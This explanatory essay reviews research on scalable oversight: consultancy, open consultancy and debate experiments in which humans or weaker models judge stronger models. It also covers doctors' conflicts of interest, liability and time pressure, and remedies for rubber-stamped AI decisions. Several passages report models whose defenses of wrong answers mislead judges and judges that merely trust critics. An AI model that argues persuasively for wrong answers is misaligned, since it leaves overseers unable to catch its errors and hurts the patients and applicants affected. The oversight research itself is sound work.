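- In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer to a judge, who can often ask it questions. The researchers usually assign it the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time.
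- In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chose itself.
- In debate, a second AI can dispute the first one's answer before the judge decides.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. A doctor using a diagnostic system is usually in an open one, because the system recommends the answer it calculated to be best.

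What counts as success depends on whether researchers assign the AI's answer or the AI chooses it. In ordinary consultancy, researchers assign the answer, so a judge who always accepts it is right 50% of the time, which is easy to beat. In open consultancy, the AI chooses, so the same judge is right as often as the AI, which is harder to beat if the AI is good. A method that beats ordinary consultancy may therefore still be no better than trusting the AI.

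### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Early results were hopeful. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while chatting with a language model. They did better than the model alone or people working without it. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information, which is how one would hope a doctor uses an AI system.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

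This explanation is plausible but not proven. People presumably ask more about harder questions, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the conversations helped. The strategy also can't explain any gains on the experiment's other task, which was about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and the result on that task.

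An overseer who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than the model without checking any of its answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, knows which 30 they are, and defers on the other 70. If the model is right 70% of the time on both groups, she gets 30 + 49 = 79 right, nine more than the model alone. But she catches none of the model's 21 mistakes on the questions where she defers.

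Her contribution depends on two things:

gain over the model = share of questions she knows × model's error rate on those questions

An expert knows more of the answers, so the formula favors the expert over the end user. It also predicts that the advantage will shrink as models improve. Here are the gains, in percentage points, for an imaginary patient who knows 10% of the answers and a doctor who knows 60%:

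| | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | +3 | +0.5 |
| Doctor | +18 | +3 |

Oversight by the doctor scores 15 points higher than oversight by the patient with the weaker model, and 2.5 points higher with the stronger one. The gap shrinks because the stronger model has learned most of what the doctor knows. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion about the human advantage in the 2022 experiment.

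This prediction assumes that the person can tell when her own knowledge is reliable, but the clinicians and students who misread a positive Covid test were very confident in their wrong answers. The formula also works best for textbook knowledge. Facts about the individual case should stay useful for longer, because even a better model won't have them unless someone supplies them, for example that a patient stopped taking her tablets last month.

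### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues tested whether looking things up is enough for people who don't know an answer. Their participants were 106 English-speaking freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers had written or altered the questions so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the question.

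For each question, a participant:

1. Estimated the probability that each answer was correct.
2. Read an answer and argument from GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
3. Revised the estimate.
4. Researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
5. Gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received research guidance from GPT-4 at the second step. The guidance listed six questions to investigate, which were meant to help participants check whether GPT-4's answer was right.

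GPT-4 answered 12 of the 48 questions wrong, so participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer. They did about as well after spending around 16 hours each on research. Those with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researching GPT-4's answers also made people more confident in them on average, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart.

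Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. The participants' accounts partly support this. One who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another looked into each question GPT-4 suggested, found that the results agreed with GPT-4, and took this as confirmation.

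Some increase in confidence is reasonable, though, when a search turns up nothing against the system's answer. How much depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time. If the search exposes half of all wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise confidence from 75% to 86%. If it exposes only one wrong answer in ten, confidence should rise only to 77%. People who don't know the subject can't easily tell which kind of search they have done.

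The guidance was probably not good enough to help. When Recchia and colleagues showed experts the 12 wrong answers, the experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. If a model hasn't detected its own mistake, its guidance is less likely to direct people to it. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without, but not in the second wave.

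A current model would probably suggest better questions than GPT-4, which is now old. It would also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones could be harder for people to find. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply to simple methods and may not hold for expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate. For example, a surgeon would not have needed 20 minutes to learn what the surgery questions meant.

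An earlier experiment of theirs suggests that people do better when they see arguments for both possible answers to a question. They had 192 people chat with a language model about hard questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people chatting with it were right 69% of the time. People who first read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, still less often than the model alone. But the extended version of the paper reports that seeing both sides improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong.

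### Letting a second AI object

Debate takes this idea further by adding a second AI that may be able to point out flaws in an answer. A judge who can't find a flaw alone may still recognize it when shown. Whether this works seems to depend on who is judging and what the judge can already see.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large comparison, run at Google DeepMind, that used weaker language models in place of human judges. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, the judges were as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. With an opponent present, they accepted wrong answers less often, but also accepted right ones slightly less often.

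Debate was less impressive when Kenton and colleagues compared it with leaving the judge to answer alone. It helped when the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see, but helped only a little or not at all when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of its value, then, comes from bringing out evidence the judge can't see. This might make debate more useful to a loan applicant who has never seen her file than to a doctor with the patient's record open, though the study tested neither situation.

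*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a small pilot at New York University meant to test debate on people facing a large gap in expertise. Five people who couldn't program judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Each of the two rounds had ten debates and ten consultancies. The judges were right in 80% of the debates in both rounds, and in 100% of the consultancies in the first round and 90% in the second.

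The researchers concluded that this test, whose result looks bad for debate, wasn't valid. The models were too poor at defending wrong answers to show what a persuasive model would do. For example, one program counted the sentences beginning with "I", and the consultant had to argue that "Hello world" contained one. It appealed to the program's "metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings", which did not fool the judge. Another model refused to mislead people or switched to arguing for the correct answer. The sample was also tiny.

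By 2026 the models were better at arguing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Earlier work had left open the problem of judges who start with false beliefs. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), unlike many patients, had no strong opinions to begin with.

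People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Those who talked to a single consultant, assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, but it also finished about nine points higher.

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on questions with two answers is still a weak safeguard. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining several people's judgments after a debate. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. Confidence also helped somewhat in deciding which judgments to trust. Across the debate and discussion experiments, people were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time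 when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of judgments reached that level.

The participants were members of the public, so the experiment is better evidence about end users than about expert intermediaries. Carro's consultants did not choose their own answers, so the experiment also doesn't show that debate beats open consultancy, which is closer to what happens in a clinic. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

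Models acting as judges did not respond to debate as people did. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Accuracy did not change significantly for most of the other models. This is a good reason to be careful about using a model's reaction to predict a doctor's.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what distinguishes debates that help from those that don't. They had weaker models judge stronger ones. The stronger model first solved a problem and defended its solution. In open consultancy, the judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution, giving its reasons.

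The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so a computer could check every solution. The judge could see the problem and the proposed solution throughout.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying right answers and another for identifying wrong ones. It penalizes judges who approve everything. If a system is right 61% of the time, a judge who approves all its answers has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 38 out of 100.

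| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

Debate helped a lot in three pairs and made no real difference in two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points, which is probably the safer figure. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Oversight should produce this kind of improvement, but the explanations given to doctors and lay people mostly have not.

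According to Elasky and colleagues, two conditions separate the successful critic-judge pairs from the others. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, since otherwise it has nothing to teach the judge. The judge must also check the critic's objection against the problem, rather than just trust it or summarize what each side said.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers about the experiments, describes a debate that worked. The task involved trees, which are sets of points (nodes) that branch out from a single root. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. Given two numbers, n and s, the program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists.

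The stronger model's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. That check is too weak. The smallest possible total comes from a star, where every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of size 1:

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

With three nodes, the smallest total is therefore 5. The only other shape, a chain, gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If someone asks for three nodes and a total of 3, the program should answer that no such tree exists. But it accepts the request because 3 is not smaller than 3.

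Without a critic, the judge approved the program. It worked through the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, and laid out the results in a neat table. All the checks passed because none tested a total between n and 2n − 1. The critic then pointed out the minimum for a star and gave a case where the program would fail. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the case with n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

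Finding this mistake takes some insight, but confirming it only requires drawing three dots. The critic had turned a question the judge couldn't answer reliably (is this program correct?) into one it could (can three nodes give a total of 3?).

In a debate that failed, the critic's objection was just as easy to check. The critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0, though it was right for every n from 1 upward. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, saying that the code handled n = 0 as a special case, and approved the program. The judge could have seen by reading the code that it contained no such case.

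### Checking a claim and trusting it

The two unsuccessful pairs did more of this. Elasky and colleagues counted how often the judge had done its own checking in cases where it reached the right verdict. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time in open consultancy but only 31% of the time in debate. With a critic present, it seems to have treated its task as summarizing what the two sides said. The judges in the successful pairs checked at least 88% of the time in both set-ups.

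Even the successful judges may have relied on trust more than these figures suggest. In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues rewrote their post and added math problems, and debate now helped in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. They also found that, for the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to verify the solution itself.

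Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the problems, because a critic tends to be wrong on hard ones. But a judge that checked objections should have some protection against bad ones. The high rates of checking came only from cases where the judge reached the right verdict, so they don't show how it behaved when it was misled.

If a doctor trusts whatever a second system says about the first instead of checking it, she adds little, because her patient is then relying on the second system. That may still be an improvement if the second system is better at finding errors, but it isn't human oversight, and it fails whenever both systems make the same mistake. In these experiments the critic and the judge came from the same family of models, so they may well have missed some of the same errors.

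The math results also give a reason to be cautious about explanations. The experiments measured how well judges did when they saw only the proposed solution, when they also read the stronger model's defense of it, and when they read a full debate.

| Models (math problems) | Solution only | With the model's defense | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judge Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
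| gpt-oss-120B, judge gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judge Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The scores are macro-F1 out of 100. In all three pairs, the judge did worse after reading the model's defense of its solution. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the defenses led judges to agree with wrong answers. Debate mostly undid this damage, but only one of the three judges clearly did better with a debate than with the solution alone. On the logic and programming tasks, defenses made little difference or helped slightly. Math may be unusual because the models often reached a correct final answer through steps that made no sense, so the quality of the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

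Julian Michael, who worked on earlier debate experiments, raised two objections in the comments. He worried that macro-F1 could favor debate because judges in a consultancy agree more often. Elasky and colleagues answered this well by reporting ordinary accuracy, which also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three original successful pairs. Michael also said that a critic who is free to agree is more like a "scaffolded grader" than an opponent, and that safety researchers need to know what happens when an AI is trying to win, which the experiments don't show. But for a hospital that wants a second opinion on an honest but fallible system, a critic who may agree is arguably the more realistic test.

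A single objection was usually enough, and removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference in the successful pairs. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that during debate training, a deliberately weakened judge benefited from an extra round of rebuttal, while a normal judge did not. A patient might need more back-and-forth than a doctor, although nobody has tested this on patients or doctors.

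### What this might mean for a doctor

All of Elasky's judges were language models, so applying the results to people is an inference. Unlike a model judging code, a doctor gets tired, remembers earlier patients and can lose her license. The conditions for a critic to help still seem likely to carry over, because it is hard to see how anyone could benefit from a critic who knows no more than they do, or from an objection they misread.

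In Xu's hypothetical case of the wrong apixaban dose, a critic could have written, "The label halves the dose if two of these three conditions apply, and she meets all three." The hurried doctor would then have known exactly what to check. If the critic had written only that the dose looked high, the doctor would have had two systems disagreeing and no easy way to choose between them.

What a person already knows and can see determines which objections she can check. The apixaban objection is easy for a doctor to check, but a patient who has never seen her creatinine result would have to take most of it on trust. The mortgage applicant is better placed than the loan officer to check the objection "The bank used your debts from last March". A critic could write different objections for the expert and the affected person, which is a more promising use of the double route than sending both the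 same explanation in simpler or more technical words.

The judge's own ability still matters when a critic is available. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), language models judged debates about questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference to how often they won. This supports having an expert judge where there is one. But Elasky and colleagues note that every oversight method in the study, including debate, worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

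### When the experts disagree

Sandwiching requires an expert who knows the right answer. For many important judgments no such expert exists, so it is hard to tell how good any overseer is.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between two proposals agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 68% for revised preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77%.

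The final test has 92 such pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. The researchers' 77% agreement is approximate because Baig and colleagues often had to combine scores from different people. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Experts were therefore better judges than the models here, if agreement with other experts is the right standard. It may not be, since nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. The researchers also reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues removed the pairs they found hardest to call, which an overseer at work can't skip.

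A biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma, so researchers can measure how often dermatologists catch an AI system's mistakes. But no test can show whether a frail 85-year-old man should have had the operation that a system recommended. Good surgeons might disagree, and the answer depends partly on what he wants from the time he has left. An expert who overrules the system in such a case may be correcting an error or just expressing a different preference.

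The researchers in Baig's study disagreed over whether particular techniques would work, but sometimes one of them had simply misread the proposal and found out only by talking to a colleague.

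## The intermediary's incentives, workload and independence

A doctor who knows enough to catch an AI system's mistake may still not correct it. The system's maker may have bought her lunch, or she may think agreeing with the system is safer if the patient sues. She may have ten seconds for the case, or no authority to change the result. Experiments on doctors and AI advice mostly leave out these pressures, since volunteers reading test cases have no patients waiting and can't be sued over their answers. Doctors could therefore do worse at work than in experiments, although real stakes may also make them more careful.

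### Lunch from the manufacturer

US drug and device companies have to report what they give to doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) linked this database to records of cancer drugs that doctors gave to patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Between 2014 and 2018, 67% of the doctors received at least one payment connected with a cancer drug. Nearly all the payments were meals, and 90% were worth less than $35.

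Carey and colleagues found that spending on a doctor's prescriptions for a drug rose by 4% in the year after the drug's maker gave the doctor a payment, such as a meal. Companies court doctors who already prescribe a lot, so the researchers compared each doctor's prescribing with what it was just before the payment. The increase began in the month of the payment and faded within a year, which is hard to explain unless the payment caused it.

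Patients did not live longer after these visits, which counts against defenders' claim that sales representatives teach doctors about better drugs. The results rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than 0.74 percentage points. Doctors also began treating patients who were already less likely to die. Some benefits may have appeared only after two years, or in ways other than survival.

In *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) studied four treatments that patients probably shouldn't have had. One was denosumab, a bone drug, for a type of prostate cancer in which guidelines advise against it. Patients got it 49.5% of the time if the maker had recently paid their oncologist and 31.4% if not. Much of that gap reflects which doctors companies choose to pay. When Mitchell and colleagues compared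 the same doctors in periods with and without payments, the difference shrank to 7.4 percentage points. It was 1.7 points for an expensive version of an older chemotherapy drug, and undetectable for the other two treatments.

AI companies also pay doctors. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) counted $59.3 million in payments to 46,315 US clinicians between 2017 and 2023. The annual total nearly tripled to $14.5 million, though that was only about 1% of all device payments. Over the period, 7.6% of diagnostic radiologists received a payment, compared with 74.9% of cardiac electrophysiologists, who treat heart-rhythm problems. The study did not measure whether the payments changed how doctors used the devices. But a specialist who helps her hospital choose an AI system may later check its output, and no single patient could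 detect a bias as small as 4%.

Publishing the payments has not solved the problem, since every payment Carey and colleagues studied was public. A doctor can also have a financial stake without receiving any gift. In those years, Medicare paid 104.3% of a drug's average price when a doctor gave it in her clinic, so a more expensive drug usually brought in more money.

### Fear of lawsuits

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, modeled a doctor who cares only about her own liability. Suppose the AI system gives no explanation. If she overrules it when it is right, she bears the full cost of a claim, L. If she agrees when it is wrong, she can partly blame the maker and pays only a share of the claim, s. When the system is right with probability p:

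expected cost of agreeing = (1 − p) × s × L

expected cost of overruling = p × L

Agreeing is cheaper on average whenever p, the chance that the system is right, is greater than s / (1 + s), where s is the share of a claim she would pay after agreeing with a wrong system. If she would pay half, the threshold is one in three. Agreeing with a system that is right only 40% of the time would then cost her 0.3L on average, compared with 0.4L for overruling it. Wei and colleagues accept that a system this bad is unlikely to reach a hospital, but the incentive to agree gets stronger as the system improves.

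Wei and colleagues assume that an intermediary who receives a full explanation would bear the full consequences of accepting a wrong answer, because she could have seen the flaw. Checking then becomes worthwhile for her if she is diligent enough. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the diligence she needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.81 when the system is half explainable to 0.5 when it is fully explainable.

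That result rests on formulas that Wei and colleagues assumed rather than measured. In one of them, better explanations make the doctor better at spotting errors, but experiments with doctors have mostly failed to find this effect. The model also includes no cost for checking. If a fully explained system is right 95% of the time, the doctor's diligence is 0.8 and every mistake leads to a claim, checking every case reduces her expected cost from 5% of L to about 2%. A busy doctor might reasonably decide that the saving isn't worth her time.

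For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten US physicians about a hypothetical tool that recommends drug doses. Most said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. As one put it, "I'm the prescribing physician, it's still 100% on me." But another worried that a lawyer would one day ask why she had rejected the recommendation.

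A doctor who follows the AI only when it agrees with her makes the same decisions she would have made alone, so she avoids its mistakes but her patients get none of its benefit. The interviews were few and dealt with hypothetical situations, and what doctors say about AI is a poor guide to what they do with it. The radiologists, for example, rated AI advice as worse but followed it anyway. Still, both the model and the interviews suggest that a doctor's response to an explanation depends partly on how she thinks a court will view it. Mansi and Riedl cite evidence that doctors often misjudge their legal risk, so changing the law may not change their behavior unless someone also explains the change to them.

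### Seconds per case

All ten physicians worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI. One said that at busy times it is "very tempting to just like, not have to think about things anymore". Lawsuits against American health insurers describe what may be an extreme case of such overreliance.

Cigna's PxDx process compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the company's policy doesn't count that pairing as medically necessary, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can approve the denial. PxDx seems to be a fairly simple matching rule, but an insurer could send any AI system's proposed denials to doctors in the same way. Policyholders in California allege that the doctors signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides summarize their case,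 Cigna calls this inaccurate. It says its doctors considered the codes, the policy and other basic information, and could work quickly because the policies already reflect the medical evidence.

According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the suit also alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. If she had spent 160 working hours on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

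Ten seconds might be enough for a doctor to confirm that two codes don't match, but a clerk could do that without medical judgment. If the decision does need medical judgment, ten seconds is far too short. Either way, the doctor's signature gives the patient little protection.

In 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the policyholders' main claim, finding nothing in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. He let some of them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides planned to argue into 2027 over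 whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm has been running since November 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, says the company has had to hand over internal information in that case.

Cigna's patients also received explanations directly. The company says its letters gave the specific reason for each denial and told people how to appeal. But the policyholders' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that roughly 0.2% of patients appeal denials. Some had little reason to, since Cigna says patients who used in-network doctors generally didn't have to pay the bill. Even so, an insurer can't rely on appeals to catch errors that a hurried doctor misses.

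### Blame without power

More time won't help a reviewer who can't tell when the system is wrong, or can't do anything about it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls such a person a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure she had little chance of preventing. His examples include social workers who use software to assess families. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. A clinician faces a similar problem if a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that no human can see, then asks her to verify its findings.

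Htin also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after its software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a settlement with the pedestrian's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The example is less clear-cut than Htin suggests, because the driver had a brake and could have watched the road. But few people can stay alert for hours beside a machine that nearly always works. A company that relies on a driver to do so has less reason to fix the machine if the driver will take the blame.

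Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* asks whether a physician in this position is supervising the system or "merely lending institutional legitimacy" to it. One way to find out is to track how often reviewers overrule the system and what happens when they do. If nobody at a hospital has overruled the system in a year, either the system is unusually accurate or the reviewers don't feel able to object.

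### How a biased go-between changes the message

A patient can learn less from a doctor who has a stake in the decision, even if the doctor doesn't lie. Economists study this with models of "cheap talk", in which an informed person sends a free, uncheckable message to someone who then makes a decision. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction as the expert*, use a model small enough to work through by hand. The medical example and the numbers here are invented.

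A disease has a severity of 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The patient wants an amount of treatment equal to the severity, and her loss is the square of the difference between the amount she gets and the severity. An AI system reports the severity accurately. If the patient sees the report, she chooses the right amount and loses nothing.

Now suppose that only the doctor sees it, and that she would like the patient to have 0.55 units more treatment than is best. The patient knows this. When the severity is 0, the doctor would prefer 0.55, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so she would be tempted to say "1". The patient therefore can't trust a report of "1". At most, the doctor can credibly tell the patient whether she is ill. If she is, the patient chooses 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. Her loss is 0 when the severity is 0 or 2 and 1 when it is 1 or 3, so it averages 0.5. The doctor's modest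 bias prevents the patient from learning whether her disease is mild or severe, even though the doctor never deceives her.

The model assumes that everyone reasons perfectly and speaks only once, and that the patient can't check anything. A trusting patient would instead believe the exaggeration and take too much treatment.

An intermediary can also improve communication. Suppose the AI's developer has the bias of 0.55 and designs the AI's reports accordingly. Without a doctor, the patient again loses 0.5 on average. Suppose instead that a doctor receives the report and passes on a message to the patient. The patient thinks there is an 80% chance that the doctor wants what she wants, and a 20% chance that the doctor wants one unit more treatment than she does. Her average loss then falls to 0.27.

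This happens because exaggeration has become risky for the developer. If it reports a 0 as a 1, a doctor who is too keen to treat might turn the 1 into "2 or 3", and the patient would take more treatment than even the developer wants, so the developer does better by reporting 0 and 1 truthfully. The doctor sometimes distorts the message, but the patient gains more from the developer's honesty than she loses from the distortion.

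The benefit disappears if the developer's bias is larger than one unit, because then nobody believes its reports. Mechtenberg and Münster explain that, in a related model, a mediator can help if his bias is opposite to the expert's, but not if he is neutral or slightly biased in the same direction. Ivanov (2010) proved in *Communication via a strategic mediator* that a mediator with the right bias can help the listener as much as the best possible neutral one.

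Small conflicts of interest are surprisingly costly in these models. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the listener's average loss with the best neutral mediator, when severity can take any value between 0 and 1 and the expert's bias is μ:

loss = μ(1 − μ) / 3, for μ up to 1/2

With no information, the loss is 1/12 (about 0.083). A bias of 0.1 already causes a loss of 0.03, or 36% of that. But these go-betweens can only relay what they hear. A real doctor can examine the patient and discover that the report is wrong, which is the main reason to have a doctor.

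### What the second reader adds

The value of sending an explanation to both people depends on how much each of them catches. Here is a calculation with invented numbers. An expert reviews half of the cases, spots 60% of the errors in them and acts on 90% of those she spots:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of errors caught

Suppose that the affected person independently catches 15%. An error gets through only if both miss it:

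1 − 0.73 × 0.85 = 38% of errors caught

Having the expert review every case would do more. She would then catch 54% of errors alone, and 61% together with the people affected. If she had to review all the cases in the same hours, she would probably spot fewer of the errors in each. But as long as she spotted at least 43% of them, she would still catch more alone than she and the people affected would together if she reviewed only half the cases.

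Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the expert and the affected person miss errors independently. But one misleading explanation can fool both of them. Suppose that half of the system's errors come with an explanation that nobody sees through, and the original rates apply only to the other half:

| | Expert alone | Expert and affected person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviews half of the cases | 27% | 38% | 11 points |
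| Same, but half of the errors fool both people | 13.5% | 19% | 5.5 points |
| Expert reviews every case | 54% | 61% | 7 points |

A second reader helps only if they catch errors that the first misses. Giving the two readers different information should make this more likely, because a doctor may find an explanation medically convincing even though it contains a fact that the patient knows is false.

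Averages also hide an expert's blind spots. Suppose an AI system keeps counting medicines that patients have stopped taking, and a doctor with 30 affected patients hasn't realized it. She may catch 60% of errors in general, but she will miss this one for all 30 patients. If each patient has an independent 15% chance of noticing, four or five will notice on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85³⁰, or about 99%. One complaint could protect the other 29 patients, provided that somebody collects complaints and looks for patterns. A reviewer who handles 60,000 claims a month could repeat a single misunderstanding across far more cases.

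### Remedies

Protected review time has the largest effect in the invented calculation, but the evidence for it is indirect. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, lay people researched each of GPT-4's answers for about 20 minutes and still did no better than if they had accepted them all. Time probably helps most when reviewers know what to check. Reviewers can also meet a minimum time per case by leaving a file open. Htin suggests requiring an active step, such as having a judge write down her reasoning before she sees a software risk score and then reconcile any difference. This isn't a complete fix, because doctors who diagnosed first in earlier experiments still gave up some correct answers.

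Seeded errors are wrong outputs that a hospital plants to see whether reviewers catch them. Researchers have used them to measure doctors' overreliance, so the method works as a test. It is less clear how much it keeps reviewers alert. A hospital would need to plant many errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 30 out of 50, for example, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The hospital also has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient, and the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

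Independent auditors can compare thousands of cases and find a blind spot that no single reviewer would notice in herself. One of Mansi and Riedl's physicians wanted an auditor who knew more about the subject than she did. An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has much the same conflict of interest as a doctor whom the developer takes to lunch. The economics suggests that an auditor need not be perfectly neutral, and that one who leans toward finding fault could usefully offset a developer's tendency to reassure, though there would be more false alarms. Htin would also require organizations to report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that when one hospital discovered a problem, others could be warned.

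A plain copy of the explanation costs little to send to the affected person, and trials of patient brochures show that it can work for people who want to read it. The copy would be most useful if it listed the personal facts behind the decision, because the reader can check those. It does little for people who don't open it, as Cigna's letters seem to show.

A second reviewer can catch many of the errors that the first one misses. In the invented example with full review, a second expert as good as the first would raise the share of errors caught from 54% to 79% if she worked independently. Her judgment probably wouldn't be independent if she saw the first reviewer's decision and the same misleading explanation. A right to a second reviewer is weaker, because people have to use it. Suppose that 5% of an insurer's denials are wrong and only 0.2% of denied patients appeal. Even if every appeal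 concerned a wrongful denial and succeeded, appeals would correct only 4% of the mistakes. Automatically sending a random sample of decisions to a second reviewer would also protect people who never appeal.

A hospital should probably start with protected review time and seeded errors together. The extra time may help the reviewer catch more errors, and the hospital can check whether it does by tracking how many of the seeded ones she finds.

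### Would two notices make things worse?

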